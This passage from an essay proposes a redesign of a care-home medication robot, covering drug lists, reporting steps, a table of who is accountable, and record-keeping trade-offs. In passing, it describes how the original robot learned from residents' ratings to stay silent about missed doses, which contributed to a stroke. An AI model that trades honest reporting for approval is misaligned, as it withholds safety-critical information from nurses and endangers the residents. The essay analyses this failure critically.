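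An analysis like this would probably have caught the care home's original mistake, since considering "breaches of confidentiality" leads quickly to asking what the robot does with secrets. But its quality depends on the list and the people using it, and Winfield and colleagues already wanted to add weak security and missing data logs to the list. Nobody has good figures for how often residents feel betrayed by robots, so designers have to guess the size of many risks. Research offers limited help. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with social and ethical questions.

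### The care-home robot, redesigned

A better robot for this home would make fewer moral decisions than the old one and would announce the important ones in advance. It would use two lists of medicines for each resident. The resident's doctor and a pharmacist would put the drugs that are dangerous to miss on the first list, and all others would go on the second. The doctor and pharmacist would review the first list whenever the resident's treatment changed. If a dying resident agreed to stop her blood thinner, for example, they would take it off that list.

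When the resident moves in, a member of staff explains that the robot will tell the nurse about missed doses on the first list. She can choose what it does about the second. The robot repeats this briefly whenever she seems about to confide in it. On the evening she skips her blood thinner, it would do the following:

1. It asks why she doesn't want the tablet. If it makes her dizzy, the nurse or doctor may be able to change it.
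2. It tells her what the danger is and that it will have to inform the nurse. It offers to wait, up to a limit the pharmacist has set for that drug, so that she can take the tablet or tell the nurse herself.
3. If she does neither, it tells the nurse which dose she missed. It leaves out her reasons unless she agrees to share them.
4. If it can't identify the tablet, or isn't sure what she said, it treats the dose as dangerous and tells her so.
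5. It records the tablet, the rule it applied, the time and what it told her.

The resident still has the right to refuse after the robot's report, though she can no longer do so in secret. The nurse still has to talk to her, and only people should decide whether she understands the risk, how hard to press her, and whether to make an exception. The robot may learn from experience how to phrase a reminder and when she likes to be disturbed, but not which secrets to keep. That restriction would have prevented the original failure, in which the robot learned from a year of residents' ratings to say nothing.

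The fourth step will produce some false alarms, and a resident whose vitamin the robot mistakes for a heart drug can fairly complain. The home should count these cases, because frequent reports of harmless tablets would break the robot's promise.

Different people answer for different parts:

| Part | Who decides | Who answers if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs are dangerous to miss | Doctor and pharmacist | The doctor |
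| The rule that the robot reports them | The home | The manager |
| Recognising tablets and obeying the rule | The manufacturer | A named engineer |
| What happens to other missed doses | The resident | The manager, for offering the choice |
| What to do after a report | The nurse on duty | The nurse, if she had time to respond |
| Keeping the records sealed and intact | The manufacturer and the home | The manager |

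The family shouldn't have to work out this table for themselves. The draft standard's single contact name helps, and in this home it should be the manager's. She answers first and has to bring in the doctor or the engineer if the question is theirs. Naming a nurse instead would make her the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

### Trading trust for clarity

Some design choices, such as letting each resident choose her own settings, make residents trust the robot more but also make it harder to say who is responsible. A resident has good reason to trust a robot that does what she asked, but if she falls ill after missing thirty vitamins, the home can say that she chose this. The manager should still have to show that someone explained the choice to her and reviewed it when her health changed.

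Designers also choose how the robot speaks. "I've decided to tell the nurse because I'm worried about you" sounds sincere, and people may warm to it. But it suggests that the robot made the decision itself, and in the experiments on blame, people shifted blame towards machines that seemed to choose for themselves. "The home requires me to report this" makes clear who is responsible but sounds bureaucratic. The robot could say, "The home has me report it when you miss this tablet, because missing it could cause a stroke." This is less affectionate than the first version, but it is true, and the resident knows whom to complain to.

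Recording more can also do harm. Full recordings of every conversation would give investigators the clearest evidence, but residents would probably learn to say nothing near the robot. Suppose residents skip 20 doses a year that are dangerous to miss, and hide the tablets from the camera. If they admit 15 of these to a robot that keeps only short decision records, but only 5 to one that records everything they say, full recording leaves the nurse unaware of ten more missed doses.

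Staff face a similar choice about whether to protect what people say to an inquiry. Aviation investigators keep their work separate from blame so that pilots and engineers will admit mistakes, and Winfield and colleagues want the same for investigations of robot accidents. A nurse is more likely to say that she had stopped looking in the cups if she knows that nobody can use her statement to discipline her. The home could then fix the problem for the next resident. But the daughter of the woman who had the stroke wants to know who failed her mother, and an inquiry that protects the nurse's statement may keep that from her. The home could give the robot's records to the safety inquiry and the family's lawyers, and protect only what staff say to the inquiry. The daughter would learn what the robot did and which rule it followed, though she might have to go to court to find out what the nurse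 knew.
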